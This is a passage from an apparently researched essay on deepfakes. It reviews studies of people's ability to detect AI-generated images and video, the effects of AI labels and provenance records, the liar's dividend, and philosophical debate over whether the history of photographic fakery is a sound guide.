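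Shykula and colleagues found that people recognised 52.6 per cent of the generated clips as fake, and wrongly called 24 per cent of the recorded clips fake. Someone guessing would call both kinds fake equally often, so these viewers could tell them apart to some extent, and the paper's description of the 52.6 per cent as barely above chance slightly understates their performance. But they could barely distinguish genuine footage from clips that LTX 2.3 had made from the first frame of a real video. They called 25 per cent of those clips fake, about the same as for genuine footage.

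The highest score in the table, from Shi and colleagues, is harder to explain. They showed every clip twice and recorded where people looked. In one generated clip, a dispenser pours juice but the level of the liquid never changes. Viewers watched the stream the first time and paid more attention to the level the second time. Repeat viewing alone may not explain the score, because Shykula and colleagues also let people replay clips, and their viewers recognised only 47.5 per cent of those from the same generator, Veo 3.1. The difference may be that pouring juice gives a generator more chances to make a visible mistake than a talking head does.

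AI-generated news pictures seem to be at least as hard to spot as everyday ones. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) reports that people spotted 58 per cent of AI images of everyday life but 40 per cent of those showing subjects such as war, disaster and politics. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), reviewers who could also answer "uncertain" correctly identified 60 per cent of generated crisis videos and 72 per cent of real ones.

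Older results look similar. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues report in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* that more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements in an online Microsoft quiz and got 62 per cent right. The quiz used images from generators such as DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6. Each team chooses its own pictures, so the similar scores do not mean that generators have stopped improving. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, deliberately picked difficult Midjourney portraits, and his 165 users scored 54 per cent.

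Training helps people recognise generated faces. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) taught people to look for flaws such as malformed teeth or hair that merges with skin. Participants' accuracy improved for most generators and had not fallen significantly five months later. However, the flaws differed from one generator to the next.

People also mistake genuine photographs for synthetic ones. Tan and colleagues' participants did so with 36 per cent of the genuine photographs, including just over half of those showing receipts and lists. People misjudge their own ability too. The weakest quarter of Xue and colleagues' participants predicted they would get 59 per cent right and got 45 per cent, while the best quarter predicted 64 per cent and got 82. In a Verasight survey of 1,000 US adults in November 2025, 71 per cent were at least somewhat confident that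 they could recognise AI video, so many of the people who most need labels may not think they need them.

All these tests probably overstate how well people spot fakes while scrolling through a feed, because the participants knew that they had to look for them. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) reports that people who know a video may be AI-generated switch from watching it passively to searching it for flaws.

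### Whether people notice a label

In November 2025, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues reported an experiment in which 2,870 British adults read the same news article. Some saw it with a news agency's photograph, credited or uncredited, and others with a matching AI image, labelled or unlabelled. Participants did not remember well where the picture had come from, and many thought that even the real photograph was synthetic. The labels did little to correct these mistakes.

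Believing that the picture was AI-generated reduced people's demand for the outlet's newsletter, and their opinion of its quality, by about 10 percentage points, even when the photograph was genuine. A newspaper could therefore pay a photographer and still lose readers who assume the picture is AI-generated.

People can take in a label if it is hard to miss. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 94.6 per cent of participants who saw an authorship label believed it. But they were reading short policy messages in a survey, a setting closer to the laboratory tests of body-image labels than to a busy news page.

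### When "AI-generated" sounds like "false"

An AI label describes how someone made a picture, but viewers may think it also tells them whether the accompanying claim is true. A charity might illustrate an accurate report about a famine with a generated picture to avoid exposing a real family. If readers take the label to mean "false", they will doubt that the famine is real.

An experiment summarised in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) found that labels can lead people to confuse the authenticity of a picture with the truth of the information beside it. Labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with generated images, as intended, but also made people more sceptical of true claims illustrated in the same way. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* raises the same concern.

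An explanation may soften the effect. *Unspectacular Feed* describes another experiment, in which people learned why a news organisation had used a generated image. They responded better when the reason was protecting somebody's privacy than when it was saving money, but they still trusted the organisation less than if it had used a photograph.

### Belief, sharing and influence

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared process-based labels, which describe how the content was made, for example that it is AI-generated, with harm-based labels, which warn that it may mislead. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post. Harm warnings, with or without a mention of AI, were better suited to discouraging sharing.

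The watermark detectors now in use can identify a clip as AI-generated, but not as misleading. Labelling a clip as misleading is more effective, but the platform would need somebody to judge the clip's claim, which takes longer and invites accusations of bias.

Xue and colleagues found that participants who were too sure of their judgements were more willing to share videos they took for human-made, but less willing to share those they took for AI-generated. A label that viewers believed might therefore reduce sharing by making them sure that a clip was AI-generated. But this is only a correlation, and all participants had to judge each video's source at the same time as they answered questions about sharing.

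Labels seem to affect persuasion less. In the experiment with policy messages, some of the 1,601 American participants were told that an AI model had written the text. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the label did not significantly reduce this effect, even though almost everyone believed the label. However, these were written arguments, which readers can judge without knowing who wrote them. A picture of an event, by contrast, is worthless as evidence if the event never happened.

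The most troubling results for video come from Clark and Lewandowsky, in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*. They ran three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, using deepfakes in which someone confesses to a crime or moral transgression. According to the supplement, the video in two of the experiments shows a fictional local politician sitting in a bar and talking quietly to someone out of view. Many participants still relied on the video when they judged guilt, even after a warning that it was fake, including people who said they believed the warning.

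The participants had never heard of Carter, though, and most of what they knew about him came from the video. When asked whether he was guilty, they may have relied on it because they had little else to go on, or because they assumed the researchers wanted them to consider it. The effect could be weaker for a politician whom viewers already know. But PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment in which fact-checks failed to repair the damage deepfakes did to politicians' reputations.

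*An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) found that homemade deepfakes gave some of its 443 participants false memories of invented political scandals, but were not consistently more effective than plain text. A follow-up with 300 people found no lasting change in beliefs or memories after the researchers debriefed them. A debriefing explains what was false and why the person saw it, which is much more than a platform's two- or three-word label does.

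### Showing people where a picture came from

Content Credentials can also help show that a photograph is genuine. *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries* reports an experiment with 6,114 people from the audiences of six major news sources in the United States, Britain and Norway. Each participant saw six article previews with images, with or without a provenance label. The labels made the images seem more transparent and credible, and increased trust.

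In similar research at the BBC, provenance information mainly increased trust in pictures that people did not already trust, while pictures above a medium level of trust gained little, according to Research Live's *Trust in news media could be boosted by including image provenance*. This would help a newsroom publishing a bystander's surprising footage, but it would equally help a forger who had obtained a valid signature, as Adam Horshack did with his Nikon, because greater trust does not make viewers better at telling honest pictures from dishonest ones.

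In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), Feng, Ritchie and colleagues showed social media posts to 595 people in the United States and Britain, with and without provenance information. This information often led people to doubt deceptive pictures, especially when it showed that a picture combined several images. But when the provenance information was incomplete or invalid, some participants also stopped believing honest pictures, because they confused the reliability of the information with that of the picture.

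The provenance record on a genuine photograph can break by accident. If viewers take the break as a sign of fakery, a system meant to protect genuine photographs will sometimes discredit them.

### The pictures without a label

When a platform labels only some fakes, viewers may trust the unlabelled ones more, which psychologists call the implied-truth effect. Suppose a feed contains 100 pictures of a flood, 60 generated and 40 recorded, and the platform labels 20 of the generated ones, roughly the share that Indicator found in its first audit. Of the 80 unlabelled pictures, 40 are recorded, so an unlabelled picture has a 50 per cent chance of being genuine, up from 40 per cent before labelling.

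A careful viewer is right to trust the unlabelled pictures slightly more, but that extra trust also extends to the 40 fakes that the platform missed. A viewer who assumes that the platform labels every fake will believe all 40.

Labelling some items can make unlabelled ones seem more credible. Researchers first established this effect for warnings on disputed claims. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), it persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. There is also some evidence of it for AI labels. In the experiment on true and false claims that *Unspectacular Feed* summarises, labelling generated images made people more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made ones. The problem therefore extends beyond fakes that a detector misses to genuine photographs with false captions. These photographs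 correctly get no AI label, and viewers may take its absence as support for the caption.

Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *Seeing is not believing*, 100 people watched videos. One group began with clearly disclosed AI videos and the other with human-made ones, and then both watched human-made videos. The group that started with AI was more doubtful about the later videos and less confident in its judgements. But the comparison group had seen no AI videos, so the doubt may have come from the AI videos themselves rather than the disclosure. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to show both groups the same AI videos and label them for only one group.

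The face evaluation paper also describes an experiment with Airbnb host profiles, all written by people. Telling readers that AI had written a profile reduced their trust only if they thought they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. Viewers of a mixed feed may likewise become warier of everything in it.

A viewer who relies on the platform to catch fakes has reason to trust an unlabelled picture, but one who mainly learns from the labels that fakes are common has reason to doubt it. Perhaps the same person can have both reactions. Existing experiments do not establish which is more common in an ordinary feed.

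### Labels outside the laboratory

Social media companies could test whether labels affect sharing by showing a label to a random half of the people who see a generated clip, then comparing how often each half shares it. Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers push for AI labels* calls on companies to publish more about the effects of their labels. Outside researchers can count labels, as the audits of 2025 and 2026 did, but they usually cannot see how each viewer responded.

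In October 2026, Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) examined a supposed security camera video of a bull shark in a canal in Cape Coral, Florida. Meta had labelled the video as AI on Instagram, and its creator had done so on TikTok and Facebook, but the fact-checkers still thought it needed debunking.

A month later, Lead Stories debunked a video of "powerful waves" hitting Gordon's Bay in South Africa. An earlier copy on TikTok carried the platform's AI label, but a post on Threads presented the same scene as real. The people who saw that post may never have been shown the label.

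These cases show that a label on one copy of a video does not stop a false story. They cannot be used to estimate how often labels work, because fact-checkers look for videos that might be fooling people. If a label persuades viewers that a clip is generated and they scroll on, nobody has a reason to write about it.

### Dismissing a genuine recording

The same uncertainty lets a person caught on camera claim that the recording is fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. In September 2025 reporters asked President Donald Trump about a video of somebody throwing a black bag out of an upstairs window at the White House. His press office had already indicated that the video was genuine and showed a contractor doing maintenance, but Trump said it was probably AI-generated and that if something really bad happened, he might have to just blame AI.

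The liar's dividend exists only if politicians benefit from such denials. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested this in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of real scandals involving politicians, then received a response that the researchers had written for the politician. In some responses, the politician used the existence of misinformation to make people unsure what had happened. In others, he tried to rally his supporters against the opponents supposedly spreading the story.

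Both kinds of false denial increased support for the politician across party lines, and they worked better than apologising or staying silent. Schiff and colleagues report in a 2023 preprint that the denials worked against written reports of a scandal but were largely ineffective against video. The denials did not reduce general trust in the media.

The difference between text and video suggests that people still gave recordings considerable weight, decades after predictions that photographs would soon prove nothing. But the experiments predate Veo 3 and Sora 2, and in a 2024 summary Schiff and colleagues limited the finding about video to conditions at the time. Viewers who wrongly reject a third of genuine photographs may now be more willing to accept a denial. Testing this would require repeating the video experiments with people who have spent time watching generated clips.

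In another experiment, Schiff and colleagues found that fact-checking could eliminate the politician's gain. If a video is disputed, a fact-checker could cite a signed record from the camera, provided that the person filming had a suitable camera and kept the original file.

False claims of fakery can also hurt people who have nothing to do with politics. In Pennsylvania, the authorities accused a woman of making a deepfake of high-school cheerleaders vaping, supposedly to get them thrown off their squad. In 2021 video forensic experts found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the footage. The police officer who arrested her told a journalist that he had relied on his "naked eye" to decide it was fake.

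## Whether the history of trick photography is a sound guide

In the Pennsylvania case, a genuine video should have settled an argument but did not. Philosophers have debated since about 2020 whether deepfakes will make such failures common. Part of the debate is about history, because the more optimistic side thinks photography has already survived something similar.

### Video as a check on what people say

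Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, starts from testimony, the everyday practice of believing what other people tell us. Recordings serve as an "epistemic backstop" to this practice by helping to keep people honest. Sometimes they correct a particular lie, as when a tape from June 1972 revealed that President Nixon had ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's Watergate inquiry. More often they deter lies, because anyone describing a public event knows that somebody may have filmed it.

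A deepfake can damage the backstop without fooling anyone. If politicians can plausibly deny genuine recordings, everyone may decide after a few public disputes that no recording is conclusive, and speakers will have less reason to be careful. Something like this happened in Gabon in late 2018, when President Ali Bongo appeared in a video some months after a stroke and opponents claimed it was machine-generated. Rini thinks the claim is probably false, but the accusation contributed to a failed coup attempt.

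People have faked photographs for more than a century without this kind of collapse, but Rini argues that moving pictures grip people more than stills do, and that machine learning can produce fakes quickly, to order and in bulk. Perhaps her most important point is that people have been able to check photographs against video. When a still from 2019 seemed to show Joe Biden sucking his wife's finger at a rally, a journalist went looking for the video. Once people doubt video too, they have nothing obvious to fall back on. "We're falling down one ledge at a time," she said in Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019).

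This answer works for the Photoshop years but not for the nineteenth century. In 1869 there was no video to check Mumler's ghost photographs against, yet American courts went on accepting photographs if a witness vouched for them. Testimony was used to support photographs, whereas Rini describes recordings being used to support testimony. She doubts that people could quickly return to the older habits, since everyone now alive in the developed world grew up with recordings.

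### How much a video tells its viewer

Fallis (2020) argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* that deepfakes reduce the amount of information videos carry. Cavedon-Taylor explains in *Deepfakes*, a survey of the debate, that Fallis borrows his measure of information from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. A signal carries information that something is true if the signal is more likely when the thing is true than when it is false, and the bigger the difference, the more information it carries. For example, the stripes of a venomous coral snake become a less reliable warning if harmless king snakes with similar stripes multiply, even though the coral snake is as venomous as before.

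Matthews and Kidd, in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Deepfakes*, repeat Fallis's example of a video that shows a politician taking a bribe. Suppose such a video would turn up in 30 per cent of cases where he took the bribe and 0.1 per cent of cases where he did not. The video is then 300 times as likely if he is guilty, so a viewer who had put the chance of guilt at 10 per cent should now be about 97 per cent sure. If easily made fakes raise the 0.1 per cent figure to 3 per cent, the video is only 10 times as likely if he is guilty, and the same viewer should be about 53 per cent sure.

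Phones have also made genuine recordings far more common, so counting fakes is not enough to measure how much information videos have lost. An authenticity signal can restore some of it. Suppose a tenth of genuine videos carry a valid camera signature but only one fake in a thousand does. A signed video of the bribe would then be 1,000 times as likely if the politician is guilty as if the politician is innocent. An unsigned one would still be about 9 times as likely, only slightly less than before, because most genuine videos are also unsigned.

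### Trust in a practice

Rini thinks that before deepfakes, a viewer could learn from a video without relying on anyone's honesty. Habgood-Coote replies that viewers were relying on people all along. He draws partly on Dominic Lopes, who argues that people still trust photographs because professions punish manipulation, and partly on Sanford Goldberg, a philosopher who studies how people depend on instruments. Someone reading a thermometer doesn't take anyone's word for the temperature, but does depend on the people who designed, made and maintained the thermometer.

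Photographs can mislead without being retouched. Until the 1980s, for example, manufacturers and printers set up film and its processing to suit white skin, using reference cards that showed pale women, so dark-skinned faces often disappeared into shadow.

On this view, deepfakes worsen a practice in which people already tolerated misleading edits and false captions. Habgood-Coote cites the heavily faked American illustrated papers of the 1880s and 1890s to argue that the practice can survive the damage, since anyone who thinks deepfakes make video worthless would have to doubt old photographs too.

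That argument is too hasty, because a practice may survive a few fakes but not many. In *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, Matthews (2023) discusses a radiologist who correctly reads a healthy scan, unaware that a hacker has added fake tumours to the others in the batch. The radiologist seems to have been lucky. But Matthews thinks the radiologist would still know that his patient was healthy if the batch contained only one fake. The proportion of fakes therefore matters, and nobody knows it for newspapers in 1890 or for video now.

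Another part of Habgood-Coote's case is now out of date. In 2023 he called most deepfakes "superbly janky", citing a 2022 fake of President Zelensky whose head sat off-centre on his neck, and stressed how much skill, source material and computing power a convincing one required. In most of the recent tests, viewers got only 60 to 65 per cent right. His point about norms does not depend on fakes being bad, but the norms matter more now that fakes are harder to spot.

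Oliver Laas, whose 2023 paper Cavedon-Taylor summarises, disagrees with the emphasis on people and argues that users trust equipment itself, as suggested by their anger when it fails. If he is right, a profession's good reputation may not be enough to restore trust in recordings. Laas proposes a tamper-proof ledger of each recording's history, which would serve much the same purpose as a signed provenance record. But trusting the ledger would still mean trusting the people who design and run it, as Goldberg argues about thermometers. Canon's and Nikon's customers relied in the same way on the companies' signature systems, which ElcomSoft broke.

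The history of newspapers is least reassuring for people outside the profession. Rini notes that bystanders' phone videos have let Black Americans confront a disbelieving public with evidence of police brutality. Lopes's explanation hardly covers these videos, since no editor could fire the person filming. Keith Raymond Harris argued in 2021 that a video largely keeps its value when an appropriate source presents it. A broadcaster can vouch for its own footage, but a bystander needs a broadcaster willing to risk vouching for the video, or some other proof of where it came from.

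### From old fakes to a prediction

Old fakes can help predict the effects of deceptive AI pictures only if the cases are similar, their outcome is known, and there is some reason to think that the causes of that outcome still operate. The comparable cases are false pictures that someone presented as records of real events, such as Appert's pictures of killings, the battle films of 1898, the *Graphic*'s composographs and Stalin's retouched photographs. Most special effects in film history, including those in *King Kong*, are not comparable because nobody presented them as records of real events.

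Photographs stayed in use despite trick photography, and American news photographers turned against faking, but no survey from the time shows whether readers trusted photographs less. Stalin's retouchers faced no similar pressure to stop faking. The history is therefore reassuring only for countries with rival newspapers and independent courts, and many people who now see AI-generated pictures live without them.

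*Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares and Artiga, 2022) answers Fallis with a useful list of possible causes, drawn from biology, where several things keep signals reliable despite mimics. Sender and receiver may want the same outcome, as hungry nestlings and their parents do. The signal may be physically hard to fake. Funnel-web spiders, for example, signal their weight to rivals by vibrating the web, and a light spider can do little to seem heavier. Faking may also leave an animal worse off than honesty would, or other animals may punish the cheat, as rhesus monkeys do when they harass one that finds food and fails to call.

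All four causes helped keep photographs reliable. Newspapers and their readers still share an interest in accurate pictures, and editors still punish staff who fake them. But an image generator needs no scene in front of a lens, so the physical constraint is gone, and faking a picture now costs almost nothing. Unlike the other two causes, these also restrained people outside the newsroom. Atencia-Linares and Artiga accept that some of the four may be weakening, though they expect photographs and videos to stay reliable.

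Their account also suggests why continued use is poor evidence of reliability. Suppose an insect gains 20 units of energy from a real flower and loses 1 on a fake. It gains on average by visiting flowers as long as more than one in 21 is real. If the fakes are carnivorous and it loses 100 units on each, more than five in six flowers must be real. People may likewise go on looking at news pictures in a feed full of fakes because a mistake does them little harm, but a court deciding whether to imprison someone needs a much larger share of the pictures to be real.

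A harmless snake's mimicry stops protecting it once predators learn to ignore its stripes. Some philosophers, including Crippen (2023) in *Conceptual and Moral Ambiguities of Deepfakes*, similarly expect deepfakes to do less harm as people stop assuming that photograph-like images are true. Cavedon-Taylor doubts this, pointing out that internet trolling became normal without becoming harmless. Some propagandists also want people to distrust every source, so they would gain if people stopped trusting images.

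### What has changed since the old fakes

Most people used to lack the money and skill to make convincing fakes. Crippen observes that computer-generated images in the 1980s and 1990s were expensive, needed experts and were usually presented openly as artifice, whereas amateurs can now make convincing fakes cheaply. The contrast is less sharp for staged scenes, since Blackton and Smith made their naval battle with cut-out photographs and a tray of water, but they could not cheaply make a recognisable person appear to speak. Falling costs strengthen the prediction that people will bypass authenticity signals, because a forger who does not want a watermark can use another generator. They matter less for signed photographs, since the forger still has to obtain a suitable camera and get it to sign a fake.

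The volume of fakes matters more to whether viewers will ignore the signals. Rini expects propagandists to flood the public with conflicting videos until people give up judging them and believe whatever suits their views. Someone who scrolls past hundreds of AI labels a week may well stop reading them, a problem no cinema audience had. Volume is less of a problem for signatures and watermarks, because software can check them in any quantity.

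In 2016 Donald Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, was accused of grabbing a reporter's arm. The campaign replied that no camera or reporter present had captured the incident, but journalists then found two videos that showed it from different angles. Rini explains that the videos were convincing because nobody thought they could be faked overnight. Now that people can make fakes that quickly, viewers are more likely to miss a label or fact-check, because many will have seen the picture before the notice appears. But journalists and courts have more reason to heed a signed time record, which could show that a video existed before a challenge like the campaign's.

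Lopes's explanation depends on punishment, but a forger who publishes anonymously has no job to lose. This is probably the strongest reason in the comparison to expect people to bypass the signals. Habgood-Coote hopes that online communities can enforce their own norms. In 2014 Shafiqah Hudson and I'Nasah Crockett started the hashtag #YourSlipIsShowing to expose fake Twitter accounts posing as Black people. Users can discredit an account this way, but its owner can open another. Habgood-Coote also suggests banning deepfake forums from mainstream sites and taking down open-source tools. The owners of those sites are easier to identify than the forgers, though nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

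Many of the best-known fakes reused existing photographs, and investigators could expose them by finding the originals, as the Pentagon did with the supposed prisoners of war. A fully generated picture has no such original. Raphaël Millière, another philosopher in Cavedon-Taylor's survey, argues that it is still never wholly fabricated, because the model learned from existing recordings, but the training data does not give an investigator one picture to compare with the fake. The staged battles had no original either, but their casts and crews could reveal the staging. The lack of an original makes bypassing more harmful, though not more likely, because a viewer has less evidence once the signal is gone. It also gives professional investigators a reason to check the signals that remain.

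Méliès's audiences knew from the setting that they were watching a trick. A film clip that appears between two news reports in a feed has lost that setting, so a label has to replace it. Experiments suggest that viewers often miss or misread labels, which strengthens the prediction that people will ignore the signals. Some fakes are even further from a trick film because they address the viewer directly. Tom Roberts, also in Cavedon-Taylor's survey, compares these to a forged court summons, and compares fakes that only show an event to a forged courtroom sketch. In 2019 fraudsters used a fake voice to take about £200,000 from a British energy company, and an employee who thinks he is talking to his boss is unlikely to look for a label.

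### Films with no signal to bypass

Trick films are an especially poor guide to whether people will bypass authenticity signals. *L'Homme orchestre* carried no signature, watermark or label in the picture itself, so nobody could strip or forge one. The closest equivalents were the descriptions in distributors' catalogues, which showmen could change or leave out. Film history can suggest how people judge pictures without such signals. The hacked Canon and Nikon cameras and the barely policed labels on retouched advertisements are better evidence of what happens to the signals, although these cases are few and recent.

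Money has a much longer history of authentication. *Every Well (Source) Can Be Poisoned*, a paper in Portuguese on deepfakes, uses cases of counterfeit currency to argue that authentication procedures are always available and can limit the spread of disinformation. This precedent at least includes both authenticity signals and people who forge them. But a shopkeeper who accepts a forged banknote loses its value, so she has a reason to check it, while someone who shares a fake video of a flood usually loses nothing. Counterfeit money is therefore a better guide to how editors, insurers and courts will treat authenticity signals than to how social media users will.

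### The fakes nobody found

The known fakes are a biased sample, because historians can write only about those that somebody discovered. Careless fakes, such as Brian Walski's and Adnan Hajj's, are the easiest to discover. The same problem affects anyone who tries to count fakes today. *The First Week I Fell for Political Deepfakes Twice*, from Justice Everywhere, describes two fakes that fooled its writer, who never saw anyone debunk either and did not know how many others had gone unnoticed.

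This bias partly supports and partly weakens Habgood-Coote's argument. If many old fakes remain undiscovered, manipulation was even more common than he describes, which supports his claim that photography can tolerate a good deal of it. But it would also mean that professional norms worked less well than they seem to have, and people may have kept trusting photographs only because they did not know about the fakes. A period in which most fakes went unnoticed is a poor guide to how people will respond to the recordings Rini fears, which everyone argues about in public.

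Histories of faking have the opposite bias, since they leave out ordinary photographs and so cannot show what share of all photographs were fake. Habgood-Coote relies heavily on Mia Fineman's book *Faking It*, which grew out of a 2012 exhibition that Adobe helped to sponsor. Adobe, which makes Photoshop, has an interest in reminding people that manipulation is as old as photography, though this does not make the book's examples any less real.

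Researchers could try to estimate the number of undiscovered fakes by having two teams search the same archive separately. Suppose one team finds 30 fakes and the other finds 20, with 10 fakes found by both. The second team has then found a third of the first team's fakes. If its 20 are also a third of all the fakes in the archive, there are 60 in total, and both teams have missed 20. But this calculation assumes that every fake is equally easy to find. Both teams would probably miss the best forgeries, so the true number is likely to be higher.
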